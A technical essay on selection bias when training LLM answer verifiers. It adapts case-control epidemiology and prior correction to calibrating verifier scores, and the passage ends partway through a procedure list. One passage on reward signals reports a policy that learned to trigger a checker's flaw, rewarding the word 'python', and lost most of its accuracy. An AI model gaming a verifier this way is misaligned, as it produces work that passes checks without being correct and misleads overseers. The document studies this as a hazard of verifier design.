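# Selection bias in verifier training data drawn from a model's own successes and failures

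## How verifiers are trained, and what a case-control sample is

A verifier is a model that scores another model's answers for correctness. Developers of large language models use verifiers to choose among several answers, withhold doubtful ones, and provide the reward when they train a model further. They usually train a verifier on answers that the other model produced, each labeled correct or incorrect. They rarely use those answers without selecting among them first. They balance the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, discard questions that the model always or never gets right, and look for convincing mistakes. These practices make an answer's chance of entering the training set depend on whether answers were correct. This causes selection bias, meaning that the training set differs systematically from the answers the verifier will later score. Epidemiologists have drawn samples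 of this type for decades in what they call case-control studies, and they worked out long ago what one can and cannot learn from them.

The *policy* is the model that produces the answers, a term from reinforcement learning (training by reward). An *attempt* is one answer that the policy samples for one prompt. Because sampling involves chance, attempts at the same prompt can differ, with some right and some wrong. The *pass rate* of a prompt is the probability that the policy solves it in one attempt. Builders can't observe this probability directly, so they use the *estimated pass rate*, the share of k attempts that succeeded. "Verifier" here also covers reward models whose training labels mark answers as correct or incorrect.

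### From attempts to training data

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes an early, simple version of the process. The researchers fine-tuned a policy on the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems they had collected. They sampled 100 attempts at each problem, about 750,000 in total, labelled each attempt by its final answer, and trained a second model to output the probability that an attempt is correct. They point out that some attempts reach the right number through wrong reasoning and still count as correct. No step in this process selects attempts by outcome, so the training set has the same proportions of right and wrong attempts as the policy produced on those problems.

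Training examples have changed little since then. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), each example still consists of a question, the model's own attempt and a correctness label, but the model now writes out a verdict and is rewarded when the verdict matches the label. A written verdict does not include a numerical score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) obtains one by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the words True and False, and then passes the result through a logistic regression fitted on 500 question-answer pairs.

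Practice varies much more in which attempts enter the training set. The *target population* is the prompts and attempts on which somebody will eventually use the scores, and an attempt's *selection probability* is the chance that it enters the training set from that population. *Variation in Verification* (2025) provides a clear example of unequal selection probabilities, though it selects attempts to evaluate verifiers, not to train them. The procedure keeps eight of 64 attempts per problem, aiming for four correct and four incorrect. On a problem with a pass rate of 0.1, about six of the 64 attempts are correct and 58 are incorrect, so taking four of each gives a correct attempt nine times the selection probability of an incorrect one. On a problem with a pass rate of 0.9, incorrect attempts have the higher selection probability.

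### Why a right-or-wrong answer gets a probability

An attempt at a maths problem is either right or wrong, but a verifier has no answer key when it is used, so it can only estimate the probability that the attempt is correct. It sees only the text of the prompt and the attempt, which contains signs of correctness, few of them conclusive. The best probability it can give an attempt is the share of correct attempts among all those that show the same signs. These signs may be crude. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large policy with a small verifier did much better than a small policy with a large verifier, and they suspect that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse heuristics.

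A running example with invented numbers makes this concrete. Of the prompts in the target population, 40% are easy (pass rate 0.9), 20% are medium (0.5) and 40% are hard (0.1), so that half of all attempts are correct. The verifier can tell how hard a prompt is, and it can run one imperfect check on the attempt. The check passes 90% of correct attempts and 30% of incorrect ones, whatever the difficulty. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, a study of how to divide attempts among problems, writes the probability that an accepted attempt is correct as

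$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha},$$

where p is the pass rate, α the rate of false acceptances and β the rate of false rejections. Here α is 0.3 and β is 0.1. On a hard prompt the numerator is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the second term below the line is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the result is 0.25.

| Prompts | Share of prompts | Pass rate | Probability correct if the check passes | Probability correct if it fails |
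|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 0.9 | 0.964 | 0.563 |
| Medium | 20% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Hard | 40% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.016 |

The check is equally reliable in every row, but an attempt that passes is almost certainly right on an easy prompt and probably wrong on a hard one, because incorrect attempts at hard prompts outnumber correct ones nine to one.

These error rates are realistic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on the MATH-500 benchmark. A rule-based checker on the same benchmark had 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances. Reasoning from base rates is also used in practice. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combines the verdicts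 of many weak verifiers by Bayes' rule. This requires, among other quantities, the overall share of correct answers, which the paper estimates from a labelled 1% of the data.

The arithmetic is simpler in odds. The odds of a correct attempt are 9 to 1 on an easy prompt, 1 to 1 on a medium one and 1 to 9 on a hard one. A passed check multiplies these odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and a failed check multiplies them by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The *log-odds* of a probability p is log(p/(1−p)), which is zero when p is one half, positive above that and negative below. In the running example, the log-odds of correctness equals the log-odds of the pass rate plus 1.10 for a passed check, or minus 1.95 for a failed one.

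An equation of this form, a constant plus a contribution from each feature, is a logistic regression. With a medium prompt and a failed check as the baseline, the constant (the *intercept*) is −1.95. The contributions (the *slopes*) are +3.04 for passing the check, +2.20 for an easy prompt and −2.20 for a hard one. The distinction between intercept and slopes is important when the sample is not random.

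### Calibration and discrimination

A verifier's scores can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely the scores, read as probabilities, match observed frequencies. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the attempts it scores at 0.8 are correct. *Discrimination* is how well the scores rank correct attempts above incorrect ones. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

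Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, set out the two common measures that involve calibration. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts attempts into B bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and actual accuracy in each bin, with larger bins counting for more:

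$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{mean score}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\bigr|.$$

Neither is sufficient alone. The Brier score does not usually reach zero even under perfect calibration, and ECE does reach zero for a useless predictor that returns the average accuracy every time. The running example shows both effects, if one computes the measures for three verifiers on the full population:

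| Verifier | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses difficulty and the check | 0 | 0.090 | 0.942 |
| Uses the check alone (scores 0.75 or 0.125) | 0 | 0.156 | 0.80 |
| Scores every attempt 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

All three verifiers are perfectly calibrated, but the calibration of the one that uses only the check depends on the mix of prompts. Of all the attempts it scores at 0.75, exactly 75% are correct, but the figure is 25% on hard prompts and 96% on easy ones. Calibration is always relative to a population, and this verifier would lose it if the mix changed.

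The best verifier has an AUC of 0.80 on attempts at the same prompt, where difficulty is constant and only the check can separate right attempts from wrong ones. The rise to 0.942 in the AUC column comes entirely from telling easy prompts from hard ones.

Real verifiers with similar discrimination can easily differ in calibration. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026), on models that translate questions into database queries, reports that raw verifier scores from GPT-4o and Claude had nearly equal AUC (0.770 and 0.776) but very different ECE (0.319 and 0.210). Both were overconfident. An ensemble of the two had an ECE of 0.031 after logistic calibration on held-out data. Discrimination can also fail. Bae screened nine reward models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that their AUC was close to chance, between 0.44 and 0.52, on problems that Llama 3.1 8B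 solved less than a fifth of the time.

### What the scores are for

How much calibration matters depends on how the verifier's scores are used. The oldest use is *best of N*, which samples N attempts at a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues did this with N = 100. Only the order of the scores within a prompt matters here, so, as Park and colleagues note, any transformation that preserves the order leaves the choice unchanged. Errors in the order, however, can greatly reduce accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) sampled 32 attempts at each of 512 GSM8K questions, and 77% of the questions had at least one correct attempt. A perfect verifier found a correct attempt whenever there was one. Accuracy fell to 53% with 10% of the verifier's verdicts flipped at random, to 29% with 30% flipped, and to 21% with 50% flipped, which was no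 better than without selection. Sampling more attempts can also lower accuracy, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the verifier scores too highly. In the experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy declined beyond about 400 attempts.

Evaluations of this use often have their own selection step. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that a verifier cut the selection error on Countdown, a number puzzle, from 24.7% under majority vote to 3.1%, counting only prompts with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. This restriction is reasonable for comparing selection methods, since the choice of method can't change the result on the other prompts, but it means both error rates apply only to the mixed prompts.

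Another use is to accept an attempt when its score clears a threshold and otherwise to abstain. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) defines the selective risk as the error rate among accepted attempts and the coverage as the share of attempts accepted. By Chow's rule, as *Odds Law* (2026) states it, the system should answer if the probability of correctness exceeds 1 − (penalty for abstaining)/(penalty for an error). If the penalty is 10 for an error and 2 for an abstention, the threshold is 0.8. In the running example, only attempts that pass the check on easy prompts qualify, which gives a coverage of 34% and a selective risk of 3.6%. If the verifier overrated attempts that pass the check on medium prompts, scoring them 0.85 instead of 0.75, the ranking would stay the same, but the system would accept these attempts too, and the selective risk would rise to 9.2%. *Certified by Abstention*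 avoids relying on the probabilities by choosing the threshold from measured errors on a calibration set, but that set has to resemble the attempts that come later.

Verifiers also supply rewards. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a verifier of mathematical proofs and used its scores as the reward for a model that writes proofs. Gupta and Joshi work out how errors affect such a signal when the reward is 0 or 1 and training compares each attempt with the average of its group. If the errors are random, the useful part of the signal is multiplied by 1 − (false acceptance rate) − (false rejection rate), which is 0.6 for the check in the running example. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a controlled experiment on arithmetic tasks in which a checker wrongly rewarded attempts containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy dropped from 85.6%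 to 0.6%.

Finally, scores can determine how much compute to use. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, then reaching a probability C of at least one success takes about log(1−C)/log(1−p) attempts, the rule that Park and colleagues use. For C = 0.99, this means 2 attempts on an easy prompt of the running example, 7 on a medium one and 44 on a hard one. The rule requires the value of p, not just a rank. Park and colleagues tested it with process reward models, verifiers that estimate from an unfinished solution how likely the policy is to reach a correct answer. The scores were far too optimistic, with an ECE between 0.10 and 0.28 on MATH-500 and between 0.24 and 0.51 on problems from the AIME, a harder competition. For the small model Llama 3.2 1B on MATH-500, the rule stopped after about one attempt when it used the raw scores, and accuracy was 23%, compared with 48% for the full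 budget of 64 attempts. After recalibration, the rule used 64% of the budget and reached 46%.

Bae disputes the rule itself for fixed budgets. If a prompt with success probability p has been assigned k attempts, assigning one more adds p(1−p)^k to the expected number of solved prompts. This gain is largest at p = 1/(k+1), so prompts with almost no chance of being solved should get little of the budget. Both rules take this probability as input. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) addresses the related decision of when to keep sampling and when to run a resource-intensive check on a promising attempt. It warns that the relation between easily obtained scores and the result of that check may vary across prompts or domains.

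### The case-control study

Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know whether an exposure such as smoking raises the risk of a rare disease. Following a random group of people for years would turn up very few patients. It is much cheaper to start from the outcome by recruiting people who have the disease (*cases*) and people who do not (*controls*), then asking both about their past exposure. Because inclusion depends on the outcome, the share of cases in the study does not reflect the share of sick people in the population.

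A case-control sample preserves the odds ratio but not the risk, as a made-up example shows. In a town, 100 of 10,100 exposed people have a disease, and so do 100 of 50,100 unexposed people. The odds of disease are 1 to 100 among the exposed and 1 to 500 among the unexposed, a ratio of 5. A study recruits all 200 people with the disease (the cases) and one in a hundred of those without it (the controls). This gives 100 cases and 100 controls who were exposed, and 100 cases and 500 controls who were not. The odds in the sample are 1 to 1 and 1 to 5, so the ratio is still 5, but half of the exposed people in the sample have the disease, compared with about 1% in the town.

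The same holds for logistic regression with any number of exposures. Breslow and Day, in *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata*, give a short derivation. Let y be 1 for a diseased person and 0 for a healthy one, let x stand for the exposures, and let the log-odds of disease in the population be α + βx. The study includes a diseased person with probability π₁ and a healthy person with probability π₀. By Bayes' rule, the probability of disease for someone in the sample is

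$$P(y=1\mid x,\text{sampled}) = \frac{\pi_1 e^{\alpha+\beta x}}{\pi_0+\pi_1 e^{\alpha+\beta x}},$$

and its log-odds is α + log(π₁/π₀) + βx. The slopes β are untouched. Only the intercept moves, by the logarithm of the ratio of the two sampling probabilities. In the made-up town that is log(100), or 4.6, for exposed and unexposed alike.

This calculation treats each person's inclusion as a separate random decision, but most studies fix the numbers of cases and controls beforehand, so they observe exposures given disease rather than disease given exposures. J. A. Anderson proved in 1972 that ordinary logistic regression, run as if the sample were random, still yields the maximum likelihood estimates of the slopes. His proof covered only exposures that take discrete values. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, extended the result to all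 kinds of exposures and showed that the usual standard errors also hold. Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000), in *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling*, gave a new proof that no regular estimator is more precise in large samples unless one assumes more about how the exposures are distributed. They also note that case-control data alone cannot determine the intercept. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) adds that the logistic form is the only one that allows the sampling to be ignored when estimating slopes, a result Kagan proved in 2001.

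The translation to verifiers is direct.

| Epidemiology | Verifier training |
|---|---|
| Person in the population | Attempt in the target population |
| Case (has the disease) | Correct attempt |
| Control (does not) | Incorrect attempt |
| Exposures | Everything in the verifier's input: the prompt, the text of the attempt, the result of a check |
| Risk of disease given the exposures | Probability of correctness given the input |
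| Sampling probabilities π₁ and π₀ | Selection probabilities of correct and incorrect attempts |

The Bayes step also applies to modern verifiers, which are neural networks rather than simple regressions. If any other function of the input replaces α + βx, selection by outcome still adds the same constant to the log-odds. The same holds for any training loss that is minimized by the conditional probability, including cross-entropy and the squared error that Cobbe and colleagues used. This result is deduced from theory and describes the ideal verifier for a given sample. How close a real network comes to that ideal after finite training has to be measured.

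Epidemiologists can usually do without the intercept because they want to know whether an exposure raises the risk, which the slopes show. A verifier needs the correct intercept when its scores are used as probabilities. Adding a constant to every log-odds doesn't change the ranking, so best of N and the AUC are unaffected, but a threshold of 0.8 or a budget computed from p will be wrong. If the builder knows π₁ and π₀, they can correct the scores by subtracting the constant, a step known as prior correction.

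All of this assumes that the chance of inclusion depends on disease status and not on the exposures, a condition Breslow and Day emphasize. People who build verifiers routinely violate it. In the running example, a builder who wants convincing mistakes might keep every correct attempt but only the incorrect attempts that pass the check. The training set then has no incorrect attempts that fail the check, so a verifier that fits it perfectly will treat a failed check as proof that the attempt is correct.

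## Recording how each training example was selected

Prior correction requires the selection probabilities of correct and incorrect attempts, and a selection probability is defined only relative to a target population. The builder therefore has to decide which attempts the verifier will score, then record every step used to get from those attempts to the training set.

### Choosing the target population

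The simplest target population is fresh attempts, meaning everything the current policy produces at its normal settings on users' prompts. A verifier that picks the best of N samples usually works on these.

Some verifiers only score attempts that survived an earlier filter. *R2E-Gym* (2025), a system for training and running coding agents, combines a learned verifier with regression tests that eliminate patches which break existing functions. If the tests run first, the learned verifier scores only the remaining patches, which are probably correct more often than fresh ones. In the running example, suppose the imperfect check is the filter, and the survivors are scored by a verifier whose only input is the prompt's difficulty. On hard prompts, 10% of fresh attempts and 25% of survivors are correct, so a score of 0.1 would be right for fresh attempts but much too low for survivors.

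Attempts made during reinforcement learning are harder to define as a target population, because the policy keeps changing, partly in response to the verifier. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. They cite a verifier that rejected 68% of a weaker generator's incorrect answers but only 17% of a stronger one's. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains that agreement with human judges on ordinary attempts is not enough here, because training pushes the policy toward attempts on which the verifier may fail. For this use, the description of the target population has to specify the version of the policy, or the range of versions, because "attempts by the policy" is too vague.

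One training set can't be a random sample from all of these populations. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) therefore test each population separately in *Aletheia*, a test bed for code verifiers. They train on programs from smaller models, where the wrong programs pass at most half of the tests. They evaluate on programs from stronger models, wrong programs that pass 70% to 90% of the tests, and programs edited to mislead the verifier.

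### The selection term

Let x be everything the verifier sees, that is, the prompt and the attempt. Bayes' rule gives the probability of correctness among selected attempts:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid x,\text{selected}) = \frac{P(\text{selected}\mid\text{correct},x)\,P(\text{correct}\mid x)}{P(\text{selected}\mid x)}.$$

The same equation holds with "incorrect" in place of "correct". Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

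$$\text{log-odds}_{\text{selected}}(x) = \text{log-odds}_{\text{population}}(x) + \log\frac{P(\text{selected}\mid\text{correct},x)}{P(\text{selected}\mid\text{incorrect},x)}.$$

The last part is the *selection term*. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local Case-Control Sampling*, derive this equation for a constant term and note that the derivation also holds when the term depends on x. In a case-control study, the term is the constant log(π₁/π₀). For the builder who keeps all correct attempts but only those incorrect attempts that pass the check, the term is log(1/1) = 0 for attempts that pass and log(1/0), which is infinite, for attempts that fail.

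If selection takes several steps, their terms add up, provided that the probabilities at each step are calculated over the attempts that survived the earlier steps. If any step is unrecorded, the total is unknown.

The equation is exact for the true log-odds, but it may not hold for a model too simple to represent them. Fithian and Hastie give a made-up example in which oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for the 10% of people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else. A logistic regression that allows only one effect of oatmeal estimates a coefficient of 1.4 in the full population. In a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, the coefficient is −0.83, so oatmeal appears to protect people, and adjusting the intercept doesn't fix that. A verifier that relies on coarse heuristics, as Cobbe and colleagues suspected theirs did, could have the same problem.

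### What the selection term depends on

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, distinguishes four cases, in which selection depends on the features alone, the label alone, both, or neither. For verifiers, it helps to split the features into the prompt and the attempt, because builders filter them for different reasons.

For the 2021 GSM8K verifier, the historical starting point, Cobbe and colleagues kept every attempt as training data. They fine-tuned the policy for only two epochs (passes through the training problems), because after that the attempts became less diverse and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts was correct fell. They used a sampling temperature, which controls how random the attempts are, of 0.7 both for the training data and at test time.

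The match with the target population was still imperfect. The policy had already trained on reference solutions to the problems that supplied the verifier's data, while the test problems were new to it. If it solved the training problems more often, as is likely, the verifier learned from a larger share of correct attempts than it later scored. Uniform sampling makes the selection term zero only relative to the attempts from which the builder sampled. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the same design, sampling n attempts per question and including all of them in the training set.

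*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes selection by label. The researchers had 1,318 successful trajectories, which are complete records of a coding agent's work on a task. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 443 of them, and a fine-tuned Qwen model produced the other 875. From each source, the researchers kept every success and drew an equal number of failures at random. Within a source, π₁ is therefore 1 and π₀ is the number of successes divided by the number of available failures, so the selection term is one constant per source. Other builders use other ratios of successes to failures, and SWE-RM's developers compared several.

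Selection by prompt is less troublesome. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) removed problems that required proofs, contained several questions, or were classified as ambiguous by a language model. *DeepSeekMath-V2* started from 17,503 competition problems and randomly sampled proofs across areas such as algebra and number theory for experts to score. These rules treat right and wrong attempts at a given prompt alike, so the selection term is zero wherever the selection probability is above zero.

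Zadrozny confirmed the general principle on Adult, a standard dataset, by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample. Logistic regression did worse when trained on this sample than on a random one, but the difference shrank as the samples grew. Naive Bayes, a method that assumes features are independent given the label, got worse as the biased sample grew.

Prompt rules based on difficulty require more care. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) had a limited budget for human annotation, so it only annotated problems on which the policy's majority vote was wrong. This is a pure prompt rule if the votes came from attempts separate from the annotated ones. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) used the same attempts for filtering and training. It sampled six attempts at each problem and dropped the problem if all six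 were correct or all six were incorrect. At a pass rate of 0.9, a correct attempt stays only if at least one of the other five fails, which has a probability of 41%, while an incorrect attempt stays almost every time. The selection term is thus about −0.89, and the filter depends on the prompt and the label together. Heimdall's filter for very easy and very hard problems would also depend on both if the attempts used for filtering became training data.

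Other builders deliberately select examples by prompt and label together. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) started with 155,000 successful and 103,000 failed trajectories on 51,000 software issues. For supervised training, they took one success and one failure at random from each issue that had both. If an issue has four successes and one failure, each success has a selection probability of 1/4 and the failure has a probability of 1, so the selection term is log(1/4) = −1.39. With one success and four failures, it is +1.39. For reinforcement learning, they used all the remaining failures and added successes by cycling through the issues until the classes were balanced. A success is therefore less likely to be selected if its issue has many successes. A second pipeline in the SWE-Gym paper caps successes at two per task, which has a similar effect.

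Selection can also depend on the content of the attempt. Hu and Chong first discarded trajectories that were longer than 64,000 tokens or had no submitted patch, 16% of the total. Their test set contains all the remaining trajectories on a random fifth of the issues, and 66% of these are successes, compared with 60% before the cut. By that measure, about 93% of successes survived but only 71% of failures. The selection term is still zero, because the verifier has access to a trajectory's length and whether it contains a patch, and every trajectory that was short enough and had a patch was kept, whether right or wrong. However, the verifier gets no training data on longer trajectories, so the builder has to exclude them from the target population or collect some.

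Rules that combine content with the label distort the probabilities. *AceMath* (2024) collected 56 attempts per problem, four from each of 14 models, and ranked them with another reward model. The training data came from the 14 highest-scoring correct attempts and the 14 lowest-scoring incorrect ones. The developers wanted to avoid correct answers that their automatic checker had marked wrong because of unusual formatting. But on a problem with 28 incorrect attempts, the 14 that the reward model found most convincing have a selection probability of zero. Average best-of-8 accuracy was 67.41%, compared with 67.07% for random sampling, which is a small gain in ranking and does not measure calibration. By contrast, the collection of PRM800K, a set of human judgments on the steps of maths solutions, favoured convincing wrong answers.

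Agreement with another model is a further criterion of this type. *Dockerless* (2026), a verifier for code patches, learns only from examples where a teacher model's verdict matched the test result, so the training data includes only correct patches that the teacher accepted and incorrect patches that it rejected. If the teacher has no more information about correctness than the verifier does, the selection term equals the log-odds that the teacher accepts. For example, if patches are correct with probability 0.9 and the teacher accepts them 90% of the time, selection raises their odds of being correct from 9:1 to 81:1, and the ideal verifier for the selected data gives them a 0.988 probability of being correct.

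The training data in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) are biased in the opposite direction. The paper trains a model to decide whether a proposed error in a proof is real, and it excludes examples that the base model judged correctly in all five samples. With the same starting figures, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.79. Both results are calculated from the formula, not measured.

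When selection depends on features and label together, Zadrozny writes, there is no hope of learning the right relation unless one also observes whatever controls the selection, for all examples, including those left out. Fithian and Hastie's method selects on both but meets this condition, because they choose the selection probabilities themselves. They fit a rough pilot model and keep each data point with a probability equal to the pilot's error on it, so surprising points dominate the sample. The selection term is then minus the pilot's log-odds. They know the pilot's log-odds for every x, so they can add them back after fitting. If the model has the right form and the pilot is good and independent, the estimates have exactly twice the variance of a fit to all the data, even when the sample is a tiny fraction of the whole.

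Some training examples have no selection probability in the target population. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) asked experts to label proofs on which existing verifiers were uncertain, and found that training on these labels could bias the new verifier toward rejection. It had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added the repairs that passed an automatic check as correct examples. A policy without such help would not produce these proofs in the same way, so no weighting can turn them into a sample of fresh attempts. The builder can only mark them as synthetic and check the verifier without them.

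| Selection depends on | Example | Selection term | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cobbe and colleagues | Zero | None, if the attempts come from the target population |
| Label | *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* | One constant per source | Prior correction |
| Prompt | Garg and colleagues | Zero for prompts that can enter | None for these prompts in an ideal verifier; weighting to restore the mix of prompts; new data for excluded prompts |
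| Prompt and label | Hu and Chong | A different constant for each prompt | Correction for each prompt from its counts, or weighting |
| Content of the attempt, with the label | *AceMath* | Varies between attempts at the same prompt | Weighting if all selection probabilities are known and above zero; otherwise new, unfiltered attempts |

### What verifier papers disclose

V, Rathee and Anand (2025) complain in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* that work on verifier training lacks clear distinctions in how researchers collect training data. Their overview groups 42 methods by type of verifier and by whether it judges outcomes or steps, but has no category for how training examples were selected.

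The more recent papers vary in how much they report. Venkatkrishna and colleagues name the models and give the number of attempts per problem (50), the temperature (1.0) and the share of tests that a wrong program may pass. Hu and Chong report how many successes and failures they started with, explain each cut and release the data, but leave out the original sampling temperature. In their main text, Garg and colleagues mention multiple attempts per problem without giving the number, and report the resulting 3,634 pairs of attempts on 628 maths questions without saying how many of the attempts were correct.

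Counts taken after selection are useful even when the counts from before it are missing. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* breaks down its 1,687 examples by source and label. Proposed errors are real in 26% of the examples from the Putnam competition and 91% of those from the Open Proof Corpus, so a model could do fairly well on this data just by recognizing the source. But calculating selection probabilities also requires the number of examples in each group before the exclusions.

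Even a careful paper's training data can be hard to reconstruct. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* reports 868 successful trajectories from the fine-tuned policy in one section. Its section on verifiers reports 875 and describes them as the same set after a length filter, which could only have removed trajectories. The difference is too small to affect the results, but only a record for each example could explain it.

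### The record to keep

Seven items per training example are enough for the corrections in the table above, wherever a correction is possible.

| Item | What becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Grouping attempts at the same prompt, and keeping training and test prompts apart |
| Policy version | Separating the effect of selection from a change in the policy |
| Sampling settings | Drawing comparable new attempts, or noticing that correct and incorrect ones came from different settings |
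| Number of attempts at the prompt | Estimating the pass rate and how uncertain it is |
| Number correct | Estimating the pass rate, and correcting each prompt separately |
| Inclusion rule | Knowing which attempts could never enter, and recalculating selection probabilities later |
| Selection probability | Prior correction and weighting, unless the other items allow the builder to recalculate it |

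The two counts are easy to lose because most of the attempts they describe are no longer in the dataset. Suppose a builder samples 100 attempts at a hard prompt in the running example, 10 of them correct, and keeps four correct and four incorrect ones. The selection probabilities are 4/10 and 4/90, so the selection term is log 9, or 2.20. An attempt that passes the check is correct with probability 0.75 in the training set, but the true probability is 0.25. A builder who has both counts can subtract 2.20 from the log-odds and recover 0.25. With only the eight stored attempts, nobody could distinguish this prompt from one that the policy solves half the time.

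Sampling settings matter most when they differ between correct and incorrect attempts. *GIST* (2026), a method for selecting data to train policies rather than verifiers, samples 16 attempts per prompt at temperature 0.3 and 16 at temperature 1.0. It then selects four correct attempts from the high temperature and four incorrect ones from the low temperature, keeping 12,744 of 50,976 attempts in one experiment. The paper documents these choices, but if someone reused the data for a verifier without recording the temperatures, the verifier could learn to recognize the style of high-temperature text instead of correctness, and its developers could not detect this from the data.

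Mixing policies can cause the same problem. *MedAgentGym* (2025), a training environment for medical coding agents, combines 2,742 trajectories from GPT-4.1 mini with 2,939 from a smaller Qwen agent and balances successes against failures only in the combined set. If one model supplied most of the successes, its style would predict correctness. *SWE-Gym* avoided this by balancing within each source. It also reports that its verifier raised the share of solved tasks to 27% with eight attempts per task when trained on both sources, but that the share levelled off at around 22% when the verifier was trained only on trajectories from Claude and GPT.

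Discarded attempts are also worth keeping, even without labels. Zadrozny notes that if the builder has lost the selection probabilities, a model can estimate them from the inputs of selected and unselected examples, without labels for the unselected ones. This works only when selection depends on the inputs alone. If it also depends on the label, the builder needs labels for the discarded attempts too.

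## Changing the ratio of correct to incorrect attempts

A builder who selects by label alone keeps one fraction of the correct attempts and another fraction of the incorrect ones, drawing at random within each group. The usual reason is to save compute. If nine attempts in ten fail, most of the training compute goes to failures, and each further failure adds less information than the one before. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, argued for this kind of sampling in political science. Their data had 303,814 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year, and only 1,042 of them were wars. A researcher could keep every war, drop nearly 300,000 of the peaceful observations and lose little precision, because each example of the rarer outcome is more informative. King and Zeng would seldom collect more than two to five times as many peaceful observations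 as wars. Sampling this way biases the model's intercept, but a simple correction removes the bias.

### The constant shift

When selection depends only on the label, the selection term is log(π₁/π₀) for every prompt and every attempt. The builder doesn't need π₁ and π₀ separately. If τ is the share of correct attempts in the target population and s is their share in the training set, then

$$\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} = \log\frac{s}{1-s} - \log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

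In the running example, half of all attempts are correct, so τ = 0.5. If the builder trains on one correct attempt for every four incorrect ones, then s = 0.2, the constant is log(1/4) = −1.39, and an ideal verifier learns odds that are a quarter of the true odds.

| Prompt and result of the check | True odds | True probability | Odds learned at 1:4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, passes | 27 | 0.964 | 6.75 | 0.871 |
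| Medium, passes | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Easy, fails | 1.29 | 0.563 | 0.32 | 0.243 |
| Hard, passes | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.077 |
| Medium, fails | 0.14 | 0.125 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| Hard, fails | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Changing the ratio leaves the rows in the same order, and multiplying the learned odds by four restores every true probability. The shift is the same for every row in log-odds but not in probability, which falls by 0.32 for a passed check on a medium prompt and by 0.09 for one on an easy prompt.

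The ECE that results has a simple form. Let D be the mean score of correct attempts minus the mean score of incorrect ones. An ideal verifier's scores average s on the training mix, and on the population they average s + (τ − s)D. All scores err in the same direction, so the ECE is the difference between this average and τ:

$$\text{ECE} = |\tau - s|\,(1 - D).$$

In the running example, D is 0.58 and the ECE is 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.126. The formula also implies that a pure change of ratio can't cause an ECE larger than |τ − s|, however poorly the verifier discriminates.

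### Prior correction

King and Zeng's prior correction subtracts the constant:

$$\text{corrected log-odds} = \text{log-odds of the score} - \log\left[\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\right].$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived an equivalent formula for probabilities. If p is the score, the corrected probability is

$$p' = \frac{\tau\,p\,(1-s)}{s - ps + \tau p - s\tau}.$$

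With p = 0.43, s = 0.2 and τ = 0.5, this returns 0.75. Elkan's proof concerns true probabilities and does not depend on the learning method, so it applies to neural networks as well as logistic regression. It does assume *label shift*, meaning that the share of correct attempts changes but the distribution of attempts within the correct and incorrect groups stays the same.

The procedure has four steps:

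1. Count the correct and incorrect examples in the finished training set to get s.
2. Estimate τ, the share of correct attempts in the target population.
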